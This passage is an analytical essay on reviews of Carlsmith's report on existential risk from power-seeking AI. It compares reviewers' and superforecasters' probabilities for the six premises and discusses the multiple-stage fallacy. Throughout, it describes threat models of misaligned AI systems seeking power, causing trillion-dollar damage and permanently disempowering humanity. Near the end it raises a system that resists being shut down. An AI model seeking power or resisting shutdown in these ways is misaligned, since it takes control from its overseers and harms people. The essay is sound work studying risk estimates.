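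After reaching 77% with three premises, Soares ran quickly through the six and got about 69%, though the form gave reviewers no reason to make this comparison. He took the gap as a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy. This is a small piece of evidence, since it comes from one person choosing round numbers off the cuff, but a reviewer who saw only the six premises could not have produced it.

He also replaced APS systems with his own concept of AI worth worrying about, roughly an alien mind that can think long and deeply enough to reach technologies such as lethal nanomachines. He expected this to make little difference, but admitted that it might account for some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith. The change might also have shifted some of the disagreement between premises. In the summary table, only his probability for premise 1 lines up with everyone else's.

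Soares gained room to describe the beliefs behind his numbers, such as his view that a machine's power could jump suddenly as its thinking improved. One commenter said the post gave a better view of MIRI's thinking than earlier writing had. The conversation also went a step further than Aschenbrenner's, because Soares answered some of Carlsmith's replies and Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, summarised his answers in the text. For example, when Carlsmith asked how the odds would change if human-level AI came only after 2070, Soares said they would be much better.

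Soares also guessed at several reasons why Carlsmith was more hopeful about alignment. Carlsmith thought the main reason was more general. He gave somewhat more weight than Soares to the optimistic possibility on many separate matters, including how hard alignment is, how suddenly AI improves and how competently the world responds, and the differences added up. This helps explain how two people can read the same report and reach such different conclusions, and it would have been hard to say in answer to any one of the twenty questions.

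Readers had trouble connecting Soares's comments to the report. A draft summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, listed his points and noted that two of them, on timelines and on the difficulty of alignment, were hard to turn into concrete disagreements with Carlsmith. Another reader regretted that Soares and Carlsmith hadn't gone further into why alignment should be so difficult. Soares himself stopped partly because he wasn't sure where they really disagreed. The form made Aschenbrenner's disagreements much easier to see, since his probabilities differ from Carlsmith's on premises 1, 5 and 6 and match on the other three.

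After publication, Garfinkel commented under the collection that he would have predicted an overall figure closer to "a couple percent" than the 0.4% he got by multiplying his six answers. He was open to the possibility that multiplying so many steps had pulled the figure down. Carlsmith replied that he was too, and was thinking about how to deal with it. The version of the form that later went to the superforecasters had one new question about the multiple-stage fallacy, which cited Soares. Forecasters had to say whether their product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and if so, in which direction.

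## What the reviewers' probabilities show

Garfinkel and Carlsmith both thought that multiplying six answers might make the total too low. To help readers judge this, the table below gives the figures that Carlsmith published with the reviews, sorted from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. The last column is the product of the answers in each row. A dash means the reviewer gave no figure.

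| Reviewer | 1 Timelines | 2 Incentives | 3 Alignment difficulty | 4 High-impact failures | 5 Disempowerment | 6 Catastrophe | Stated overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | well under 1% | well under 0.1% | <0.001% | <0.0005% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
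| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | 1.7% (five premises) |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| **Carlsmith** | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11.4% |
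| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 44% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for premises 4–6 together | – | – | >77% | 77% |

The twelve overall estimates range from Thorstad's 0.00002%, or one in five million, to Soares's "more than 77%". Seven are below Carlsmith's 5% and five are above it.

### Doubtful entries

Some of these figures don't correspond to their column headings. Soares merged several premises, so only his 85% for premise 1 is directly comparable with the other reviewers' figures.

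Anonymous 2, the academic computer scientist, is the hardest to interpret. According to notes in Carlsmith's table, the answer to premise 1 could mean either more than 99% or more than 0.99%, and the reviewer may have misread premise 6. Taken literally, the answer to premise 6 gives less than one chance in a thousand that AI systems permanently taking power from nearly everyone would be an existential catastrophe. Perhaps the reviewer was estimating the overall chance of such a catastrophe, in which case multiplying this figure by the other answers counts the doubts about earlier premises twice. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 95% raises the upper limit on this reviewer's product about a thousandfold, from 0.0005% to 0.5%, which is still only a tenth of Carlsmith's estimate.

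Wallace gave no probability for premise 6, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His probabilities for the first five premises multiply to 1.7%, which is consistent with his overall estimate of 2% if he thought premise 6 was very probable.

The complete rows have problems too. Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he found it hard to evaluate premises 4 and 5 separately. An AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage through a financial crash, a pandemic or a wasteful policy, and these would be frightening to very different degrees. He would rather have skipped premise 4 and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage", for instance by building a very successful economy of their own.

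Garfinkel was also unsure which outcomes count as disempowerment. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by computer emulations of human brains, and Garfinkel could see a case either way on whether that world would count. Carlsmith thought it depended on whether the emulations were human and how far people had intended the change. So Garfinkel's 30% and Kokotajlo's 95% for premise 5 may partly be estimates of different events.

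### Where the reviewers disagree

The total is the product of the figures, so changing one answer changes the total in the same proportion. Raising one premise from 10% to 20% doubles the total, and so does raising it from 45% to 90%.

Leaving aside Anonymous 2's doubtful answer to premise 6, the largest gaps by this measure are on alignment difficulty, where the answers run from 0.1% to 80%, and on disempowerment, where they run from under 1% to 95%. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 account for almost all of both gaps. If Thorstad had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both premises and kept his other four answers, his product would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher than it is and about a seventh of Carlsmith's. The remaining difference comes mainly from the 20% he gave for incentives.

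Without those two reviewers, the widest ratios are on other premises. Estimates run from 10% to 90% for timelines, 10% to 95% for high-impact failures, 15% to 80% for alignment difficulty, and 20% to 95% for disempowerment. They differ much less on incentives, where everyone except Thorstad gave between 50% and 90% and four people gave exactly Carlsmith's 80%. Everyone who answered premise 6 except Anonymous 2 gave at least 50%.

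The reviewers disagree on premise 5 partly because they picture the stage before it differently. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If so, a world that has reached premise 4 has probably reached premise 5 as well, and a figure like Kokotajlo's 95% makes sense. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering revising his own figure for premise 5, because the two outcomes might be more closely linked than he had allowed. Aschenbrenner gave 20% because he expected people to notice the damage and stop the system responsible.

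Everyone above Carlsmith in the table gave every premise at least 50%, while everyone below him gave at least one premise 40% or less. One strong doubt about any premise is enough for a low total, whereas a high total requires fairly high confidence in all of them. The doubts behind the low estimates are often unrelated, so those estimates support one another less than they seem to.

Wallace and Anonymous 1 are the clearest example. They both stated 2%:

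Wallace: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ 0.017

Anonymous 1: 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.023

Wallace doubted that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070 (a doubt that looks weaker after the progress of the last five years). But if people did build them and alignment proved hard, he was almost sure that some would do enormous damage. Anonymous 1 was almost sure that people would be able to build them, but expected warning shots and corrections to prevent the damage. Using Anonymous 1's 90% for premise 1 would raise Wallace's product from 1.7% to about 15%, and using Wallace's 95% for premise 4 would raise Anonymous 1's from 2.3% to about 22%. Both results are far above Carlsmith's estimate.

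A swap like this shows how sensitive the product is, but not what either reviewer would have said after changing their mind. Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems would be closely tied to learning how their goals work. Convincing him that such systems were coming soon might therefore also have changed his answer on how hard they would be to align.

Averaging the premises one at a time hides this pattern. The median answers, leaving out the blanks and Soares's merged figures, are 70%, 80%, 58%, 65%, 50% and 85%, which multiply to about 9%. But the middle two overall estimates are 2% and 3.5%. They are lower because hardly any reviewer was near the median on all six premises, and most gave at least one low answer that brought their total down. Anyone who summarises the reviews should therefore say which method they used, because the typical reviewer comes out above Carlsmith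 if the premise medians are multiplied and below him if the overall estimates are used.

In his form for Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with the report. He gave half of Carlsmith's figure for premise 5 and about half for premise 6, which together lower his total by a factor of 3.8. But his largest single difference from Carlsmith was on premise 1, where he gave 25% and Carlsmith gave 65%, which lowers his total by a further factor of 2.6. He may not have thought of this as a disagreement with the report, because Carlsmith took his timelines mostly from other people.

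Garfinkel named premise 3 as the most important point of disagreement, and it is his largest difference with Carlsmith. But accepting Carlsmith's 40% for that premise would have raised his total only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Most of the gap comes from his being somewhat more optimistic on four other premises. Bringing him to Carlsmith's total would therefore have meant persuading him on five premises, whereas two premises account for most of the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith.

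### The overall estimate as a check

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers only about catastrophes in which all six premises hold. The probability of those is exactly the product of a reviewer's six answers, so the stated overall figures in the table's second-to-last column are not a second opinion to compare with the product. Carlsmith wrote in his heading for these figures that reviewers did not necessarily calculate them from the premises. In the box for his overall figure, Garfinkel wrote that his answers implied 0.4%.

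The others seem to have done much the same. Every stated total except Kokotajlo's matches the product of the reviewer's premises after rounding, if the three figures in Soares's row are counted as his premises. The loosest match is Levinstein's 12%, where the product is 11.4%. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but not whether the totals matched what the reviewers would otherwise have believed.

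Two of the reviewers gave an estimate besides the product of their premise probabilities. Lifland put the six-premise scenario at 30% and existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at about 35–40%, so the scenario left out roughly a fifth of the risk he saw. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%. In a comment on Carlsmith's collection, he explained that he was more pessimistic than his product for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. His review also argued for giving at least some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than oneself, so the fallacy may not account for all of the 21-point difference.

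### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics had raised this problem long before the reviews came out. In the first discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter guessed that the fallacy was the main methodological reason his probability differed from Carlsmith's.

Soares gave the fullest version of the complaint. If someone breaks a claim into n steps and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, the probabilities will tend to be around 50%, so their product will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the claim is about. Six steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities came mostly from this habit.

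His example of the mistake is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 2% chance, but Trump won it.

The reviewers' answers fit Soares's formula only loosely. The products of their probabilities range from one in five million to 44%, so answering six questions doesn't push everyone towards 1.6%. But the median for the eleven reviewers who used the six premises is about 2%. That could easily be a coincidence in a group that Open Philanthropy chose partly for its disagreements.

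The formula also doesn't show why the answers would be wrong, since sometimes six uncertain things do all have to happen. Soares and Kokotajlo suggest more specific errors. The first is conditioning too little, which means not changing your estimate of the later steps enough when you suppose that the earlier ones have happened. Soares argued that if the first one or two steps happen, there is probably some underlying cause that makes the later ones likely too. If Trump survived the early stages, for instance, he was probably a better campaigner than Silver had assumed.

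Invented numbers illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments and companies handle advanced AI badly. If they do, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But each step that happens is evidence that the world is handling AI badly. The correct conditional probabilities are therefore about 50%, 82%, 89%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and the true probability that all six steps happen is 27%, about seventeen times higher.

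Carlsmith accepted this in principle and asked what the common cause might be in his own argument. He suggested a sudden and concentrated advance in AI, general incompetence in the world's response, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's equally pessimistic colleague at MIRI, was right about most things. However, he didn't see why the difficulty of alignment would have much to do with when AI arrived or how well the world responded. If so, the premises are less closely connected than in the invented example, and the correction should be smaller.

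Kokotajlo thought useful warning shots were an especially important common cause, because much of the optimism about the later premises depended on them and there were many ways the world might not get them. His own answers rise towards the end of the chain, from 77% for premise 1 to 95% and 98% for premises 5 and 6, which is roughly what Soares would expect from someone who had conditioned properly.

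The second alleged error is leaving out other routes to the same outcome. A product of six premises counts only the worlds in which all six are true. Carlsmith had already said that the real figure should be a little higher for this reason. When he asked Soares which scenarios he meant, Soares mostly described dangerous systems that people deploy by accident, even though the systems don't look attractive to deploy. One reader of the collection doubted that a system must be deployed to cause harm. He tests his own software hundreds of times on his laptop before releasing it, and he thought a dangerous system might do its damage during the tests.

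Carlsmith thought he had missed few important routes. Nearly every story about AI taking over involves systems capable of it, great damage and a loss of human control, so he regarded most of his premises as close to necessary. He could imagine worlds in which alignment was easy and people still failed, or in which nobody had strong incentives to build APS systems, but he thought these made up well under half of the total risk. Lifland's two figures suggest a similarly modest correction, though it is larger in percentage points.

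The third alleged error is avoiding extreme numbers. Someone who thinks each of six steps is 95% likely should reach a total of 74%. If that person writes 80% each time to avoid sounding overconfident, the total falls to 26%. The reviewers did use very high figures sparingly. Excluding Soares, only seven of their 64 answers on individual premises were 95% or higher, and four of those were for premise 6. Soares, who was watching for this problem, gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%.

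Very high answers were rare among people who weren't looking out for the fallacy. That doesn't show they were too timid, because many of the premises are uncertain and 50% may be an honest answer. Low answers were rare too. Only Thorstad and Anonymous 2 went below 10%, and some readers thought the resulting overall figures were ridiculous. Another reader replied that extreme probabilities aren't wrong in principle, since anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities has to give most of them a tiny probability.

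### Replies to the charge

The rule Carlsmith used for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem that holds for any number of premises, so someone who estimates each conditional probability correctly will get the right total. The fallacy, if people commit it, lies in how they choose the numbers. Leaving out a step has the same effect on the total as giving it 100%, so, as a reader of the collection put it, assigning 100% should be no more controversial than omitting the factor.

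Carlsmith also argued that some claims really do have many parts, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who estimated that probability in one step, to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, would probably make it far too high. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to divide an argument into as many steps as it really has. If a common cause links several premises, a good version of the argument should make that cause a separate premise.

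He thought his own argument had at least two parts, since advanced AI has to arrive and people have to die or lose control as a result. He thought three was close to the minimum, because reasonable people can be uncertain for different reasons about when AI will arrive, how hard alignment is and whether people will fail to solve it in time. He felt his three-premise version was too short for anyone to accuse him of adding steps to lower the final probability.

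Soares thought shortening the argument was not enough, because Carlsmith had still chosen which side had to satisfy all the conditions. To show this, he imagined someone arguing instead that humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Suitably modest probabilities for these conditions might be 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Cautious estimates therefore make survival look unlikely in this version, just as they make catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's.

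Carlsmith found the example helpful but disputed that all three conditions were necessary. People might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and a fairly incompetent research community might still solve an easy problem. This applies the earlier objection about missing routes to survival. The objection seems stronger against Soares's example than against Carlsmith's premises, because it is easy to think of ways to survive without one of the three conditions, and harder to think of ways for AI to take over without doing great damage or disempowering anyone. Soares said the numbers weren't his own, and he used them mainly to show what an argument with this structure feels like.

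Working through both versions and explaining why they disagree might give a better answer than either version alone. Soares recommended this, and Carlsmith said he hoped to do more with versions built around the factors that drive several premises at once. Open Philanthropy did not ask for this comparison in the twenty questions it sent its reviewers.

### Evidence from the reviewers themselves

Three reviewers gave some sign of what probability they believed apart from the six-step product, and in each case it was higher than the product. Kokotajlo and Soares already distrusted the method. Garfinkel's case is more informative because he had no prior complaint about the method and was among the more optimistic reviewers, yet he had expected a couple of percent rather than 0.4%.

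That is a fivefold difference, but modest changes to a few probabilities can produce one. If Garfinkel had given 45% instead of 30% for premise 1, 30% instead of 15% for premise 3, and 50% instead of 30% for premise 5, his total would have been 2%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in something like permanent disempowerment is 30% or 50%, so the two totals fit what he thought about equally well.

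It is also not obvious whether the direct guess or the product of the step probabilities deserves more trust. Forecasters separate the steps to find doubts that a direct guess may leave out. A surprising product is a reason to recheck both numbers, but it does not show which one to change.

Good Judgment later asked its superforecasters about this, but only after they had answered the six premises. A fairer test would give some people only the overall question and others only the premises, then compare the resulting overall probabilities. With only twelve reviewers, that test would have been inconclusive, because their estimates differed by a factor of millions and moving one sceptic to the other group could have reversed the result.

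## The same survey given to 21 superforecasters

Good Judgment chose the second panel by forecasting record, whereas Open Philanthropy had chosen its first reviewers partly for their opinions. Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $231,000, which works out to $11,000 for each of the 21 reviewers, though the money also paid for forecasts on separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

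Good Judgment labelled ten of the 21 as AI experts and eleven as non-experts, and identified them only by number. Seventeen let Good Judgment publish their reviews. The four who declined were all AI experts, so readers can check the reasoning of only six of the ten experts.

### Three rounds

The forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and where other superforecasters added their own. It reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round of updates. The headline figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts at that point. Good Judgment regards teamwork as part of its method. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* criticizes a comparison of superforecasters with AI systems partly because the superforecasters had to work without teams.

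| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Panel alone, September 2022 | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2 Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4 High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6 Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the column | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

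The last two columns may reflect more than discussion, because new people had joined by May and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. Those releases may explain more of the rise on timelines than the forecasters' discussion does.

By May the panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much more optimistic on the last three. Multiplying its first four medians gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagreed mainly about whether such damage would grow into an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of that at 38% (0.40 × 0.95), while the panel's medians imply 2% (0.05 × 0.40). Aschenbrenner had disagreed with Carlsmith on the same point two years earlier.

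### Inside the medians

The first-round answers vary about as much as those of the 2021 reviewers, with stated totals from roughly zero to 15%. The median was 0.15% for the AI experts and about 0.35% for the non-experts, so the experts were no closer to Carlsmith's estimate.

Forecasters arrived at low overall probabilities for different reasons. One AI expert was certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems and that safe ones would be much harder to make, but gave a one in 100,000 chance that any of them would do high-impact damage. One non-expert gave 100% to both alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but only 20% to disempowerment. Another gave only a 5% chance that people would be able to build APS systems by 2070.

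The panel split most oddly on Premise 6. Nine of the twenty forecasters who gave a clear figure put it at 95% or more, as Carlsmith had, while seven put it at 20% or less. The median was 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the non-experts. It is hard to see why expertise in AI would make someone think that permanently losing control of the future matters less. Some of the experts may have expected a world run by AI systems to go well for people or to be valuable in itself, and others may have misread the question.

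Two AI experts seem to have misread the survey, giving the probability that each event will happen rather than its probability if the earlier premises are true. One gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, although the six answers multiply to 0.007%. The other gave 40%, 15% and 10% for the same premises and 15% overall, although the product is 0.4%. If they did misread it, their actual estimates are the stated 5% and 15%, at or above Carlsmith's original estimate. Converting their answers to conditional probabilities raises the first-round median for disempowerment from 13.5% to 20%.

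Misunderstandings like these can reach the published data unnoticed. Carlsmith caught two other problems and adjusted the public figures after talking to Good Judgment. One forecaster had answered everything twice, under two definitions of strategic awareness, so Carlsmith averaged the answers. Another forecaster's entries of 0.01% did not fit their written review, so he replaced them with figures the text seemed to warrant. He disclosed both changes, but he was editing the answers of people reviewing his own report.

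### Why 1% and 0.2% are both the panel's answer

Multiplying the May medians gives 0.2%, but the median of the panel's overall estimates was 1%. As with the 2021 reviews, the two numbers can differ without either being an error, because few people give the median estimate for every premise.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities for two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The median answer for each premise is 10%, and the product of those medians is 1%. If the third forecaster gives 90% for both premises instead, the median total is still 9%, but the product of the medians is 81%.

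The product of the medians can therefore be higher or lower than the stated median. On this panel it was three times the stated median in September, much as it had been among the 2021 reviewers, and a fifth of it by May. Forecasters may also have stated totals that they didn't get by multiplying. The 1% is the better summary of what the panel believed, because each forecaster had a complete view of the question when giving that answer, while possibly no forecaster held all six of the May medians.

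### The added question and the answers on AGI

The survey's new question asked forecasters whether multiplying had distorted their totals, and the first-round numbers show how many acted on it. The stated total can be compared with the product for nineteen of the 21. Fourteen gave a total equal or close to the product. Two are the AI experts whose answers look unconditional. One non-expert rounded up from 2.8% to 5%, and another went down from 16% to 12%. The last stated "20% or around 0%", with premises that multiply to about two in a million.

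Few respondents changed their totals when asked a question that named the multiple-stage fallacy and listed the ways to commit it. This is evidence against the idea that most people have a much higher direct estimate that the six steps suppress, but it is only mild, because people find it hard to reject a total they have just computed.

In answer to the supplementary questions, the panel put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% and the chance that people would be able to build APS systems by then at 80%. These estimates are compatible, because an APS system has to beat the best humans at only some powerful tasks. Carlsmith accepts this but doubts that the difference in definitions justifies so large a gap.

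If the panel meant both figures, then in at least half of the scenarios where it accepted premise 1, it was picturing systems well short of AGI. Such systems could plausibly do a trillion dollars of damage but would be much less likely to permanently disempower everyone, so a generous reading of premise 1 may explain part of the 5% on premise 5. The panel also gave a 6% chance that loss of control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying this by the 40% gives 2.4%, more than twice the panel's answer to Carlsmith's question, though it allows 130 more years for the catastrophe.

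### Carlsmith's reasons for moving only a little

A year before the panel finished, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate above 10%, so the gap was at least tenfold. He wrote that he had shifted somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to trust bare numbers from forecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would estimate a lower risk than he did. In a footnote he added that the last premise is largely a matter of ethics, which made him less inclined to defer.

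The footnote is correct about premise 6, but that premise explains little of the disagreement. Replacing the panel's 40% for that premise with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product of the medians from 0.2% to 0.5%. Replacing its 5% for disempowerment with his 40% raises the product eightfold. Most of the difference comes from disagreement about whether people could recover from a disaster caused by AI, which is an empirical question.

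Carlsmith's point about having expected lower numbers is sound but incomplete. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks it 80% likely that the panel's estimate will be lower. If a higher estimate would move him to 14%, a lower one must move him to 9%, because the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, have to average to 10%. A result he mostly expected can therefore shift him only slightly. Carlsmith makes a version of this argument and says he would probably have predicted the direction, though he never wrote down a forecast. But the argument also requires him to have expected the size of the gap, and he doesn't say whether 1% was lower than he had imagined.

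The failure of the written arguments to persuade him is the weakest reason, because his own report didn't persuade most of the forecasters either. They had read it, and it argues at far greater length than any of their reviews, but most of their estimates stayed well below his. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that debate changed estimates little in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project it ran in April and May 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy. It brought together eleven experts in relevant fields who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the other group's from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's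 arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement.

Both groups thought that AI better than people at almost all economically relevant thinking would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the worried group at 88%. As on the Good Judgment panel, they disagreed about what such systems would then do. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, expected killing everyone to remain difficult, and had more confidence in society's response. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which would include an argument with six premises in a row. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing people as the main force deciding the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

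### The forecasters' record on AI

Carlsmith's remaining reason, that superforecasters' long-range accuracy is unproven, can now be checked against some results. Superforecasters earned the title on questions that closed within about a year, according to Kokotajlo (2019) in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Two years later, he became one of the report's more pessimistic reviewers. Few studies compare such forecasters with experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reviewed these studies and concluded that in the best one, forecasters and health professionals had done about equally well.

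The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, overlapping with the first Good Judgment round. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money for persuading others. Some participants blamed the format. One found other people's notes hard work to read and had forgotten the question by the time feedback arrived, often more than a week later.

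By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, they had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. They had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Their assumption of slow change was more accurate for climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that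 extends the current trend.

Carlsmith and the panel disagreed about premise 5 but hardly about when AI would arrive, and the panel's timelines were if anything shorter than his. Superforecasters' bad record on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't directly discredit the panel's 5%, but it does weaken the assumption behind it. Confidence that people will contain a trillion-dollar disaster depends partly on the disaster growing slowly enough for institutions to respond, and superforecasters had been wrong about the speed of AI progress.

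The forecasters have since changed their views on timing. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a later panel that surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster dates AGI to 2047 and the median expert to 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The 2023 Good Judgment panel put the chance of AGI at 12% by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, which on the same assumption gives a median date of around 2060. The people and definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasts moved more than a decade earlier in three years.

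None of this shows that Carlsmith's number is better. The tournament's results also showed no link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how high they put the long-run risks, so the record doesn't favour people who were more worried either. Groups with good records disagree too. One reader of the tournament results noted that Samotsvety (Lifland's group) and the site Metaculus had both done very well in a forecasting contest and both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did, though he admitted that this was a tiny sample.

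It is reasonable to give the panel about as much weight as a similarly sized group of informed experts. The geometric mean of the panel's 1% and a 10% estimate is about 3%. Carlsmith moved his estimate less than that. The evidence on long-range accuracy supports his caution, but it doesn't quite justify so small a shift.

### What a number without a persuasive argument is good for

Carlsmith gives the superforecasters' numbers little weight, partly because their written arguments did not convince him. This is in some tension with his suspicion that much of forecasting skill lies in how heavily someone weighs each consideration, which is hard to argue about and may not appear in their writing. If he is right, a forecaster can write a poor review and still give a good estimate, so the reviews don't show well how far to trust the numbers.

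A commenter on the institute's 2023 project suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to make a long argument, whereas a sceptic can point to history. Another replied that this was probably true but didn't make the long arguments more convincing. Taking the opposite view to Carlsmith, this commenter argued that if an argument fails to persuade clever people with good predictive records, that is a strong sign that it can't overcome the usual presumption against long arguments about the future. Both commenters have a point, but applying the second one's rule would have meant dismissing the people who expected a gold medal at the Olympiad.

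Good Judgment's panel answered in percentages, which may have affected its forecasts. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff expected superforecasters to be less vulnerable to this effect, but its size had surprised the team.

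A funder deciding how much to spend on AI safety can use an overall estimate of 1% from forecasters with a track record, even without an explanation. An author needs to know what to fix, which an overall estimate doesn't show. The six-premise form partly makes up for this by showing which premises a reader disagreed with, even when the reader's reasons are thin. Here, the superforecasters nearly agreed with Carlsmith about a trillion dollars of damage but did not believe the step from there to permanent loss of control. Carlsmith had considered raising his own estimate for that step after reading Soares.

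## Objections the reviewers raised and what the author did with them

Many of the 2021 reviewers gave Carlsmith written arguments as well as numbers. A reviewer of a report like his can object that a fact is wrong, that a conclusion does not follow from the reasons for it, that a key term is too vague to judge, that the author overlooked a way events could unfold, or that a probability has little support.

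Garfinkel's and Soares's reviews contain all of these complaints except the first. Neither reviewer corrected a fact in the report. That isn't very surprising, since most of the report concerns what might happen by 2070, and none of the twenty questions asked reviewers to check a source. The only writing error that came up was Garfinkel's. One of his sentences compared planning with planning, so Carlsmith asked whether he had left out a "not".

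### What would count as losing power

In the answers that Open Philanthropy published, Garfinkel called the report much clearer than almost all other writing on misaligned AI. But he was unsure what Carlsmith meant by the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity, the event the argument leads up to. Some outcomes obviously qualify, such as AI systems killing everyone, or an AI government that imprisons people and takes no input from them. Garfinkel didn't know whether Carlsmith mainly had these in mind, or what else would count.

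Carlsmith replied that they were close to what he usually imagined. He also included futures in which people aren't persecuted but lack the resources to pursue their own ends, especially on the cosmic scale he thinks would otherwise be possible. This much wider category might include a future in which people live comfortably on Earth while AI systems control everything beyond it.

Garfinkel also raised a milder case, in which a system acts as if it cares about human welfare but resists being shut down, like a dictator who is good in most ways but determined to stay in office. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this wasn't the relevant kind of disempowerment if people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. His test seems to depend more on who controls resources than on who can shut the system down.

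The choice of test affects premises 5 and 6. If only death and imprisonment count, premise 5 becomes less likely and premise 6 almost certain. Under the wider test, premise 5 becomes more likely, but premise 6 should get a lower probability because more of the outcomes that satisfy premise 5 may be tolerable. Two reviewers who expected the same future could therefore have given quite different probabilities for both premises.

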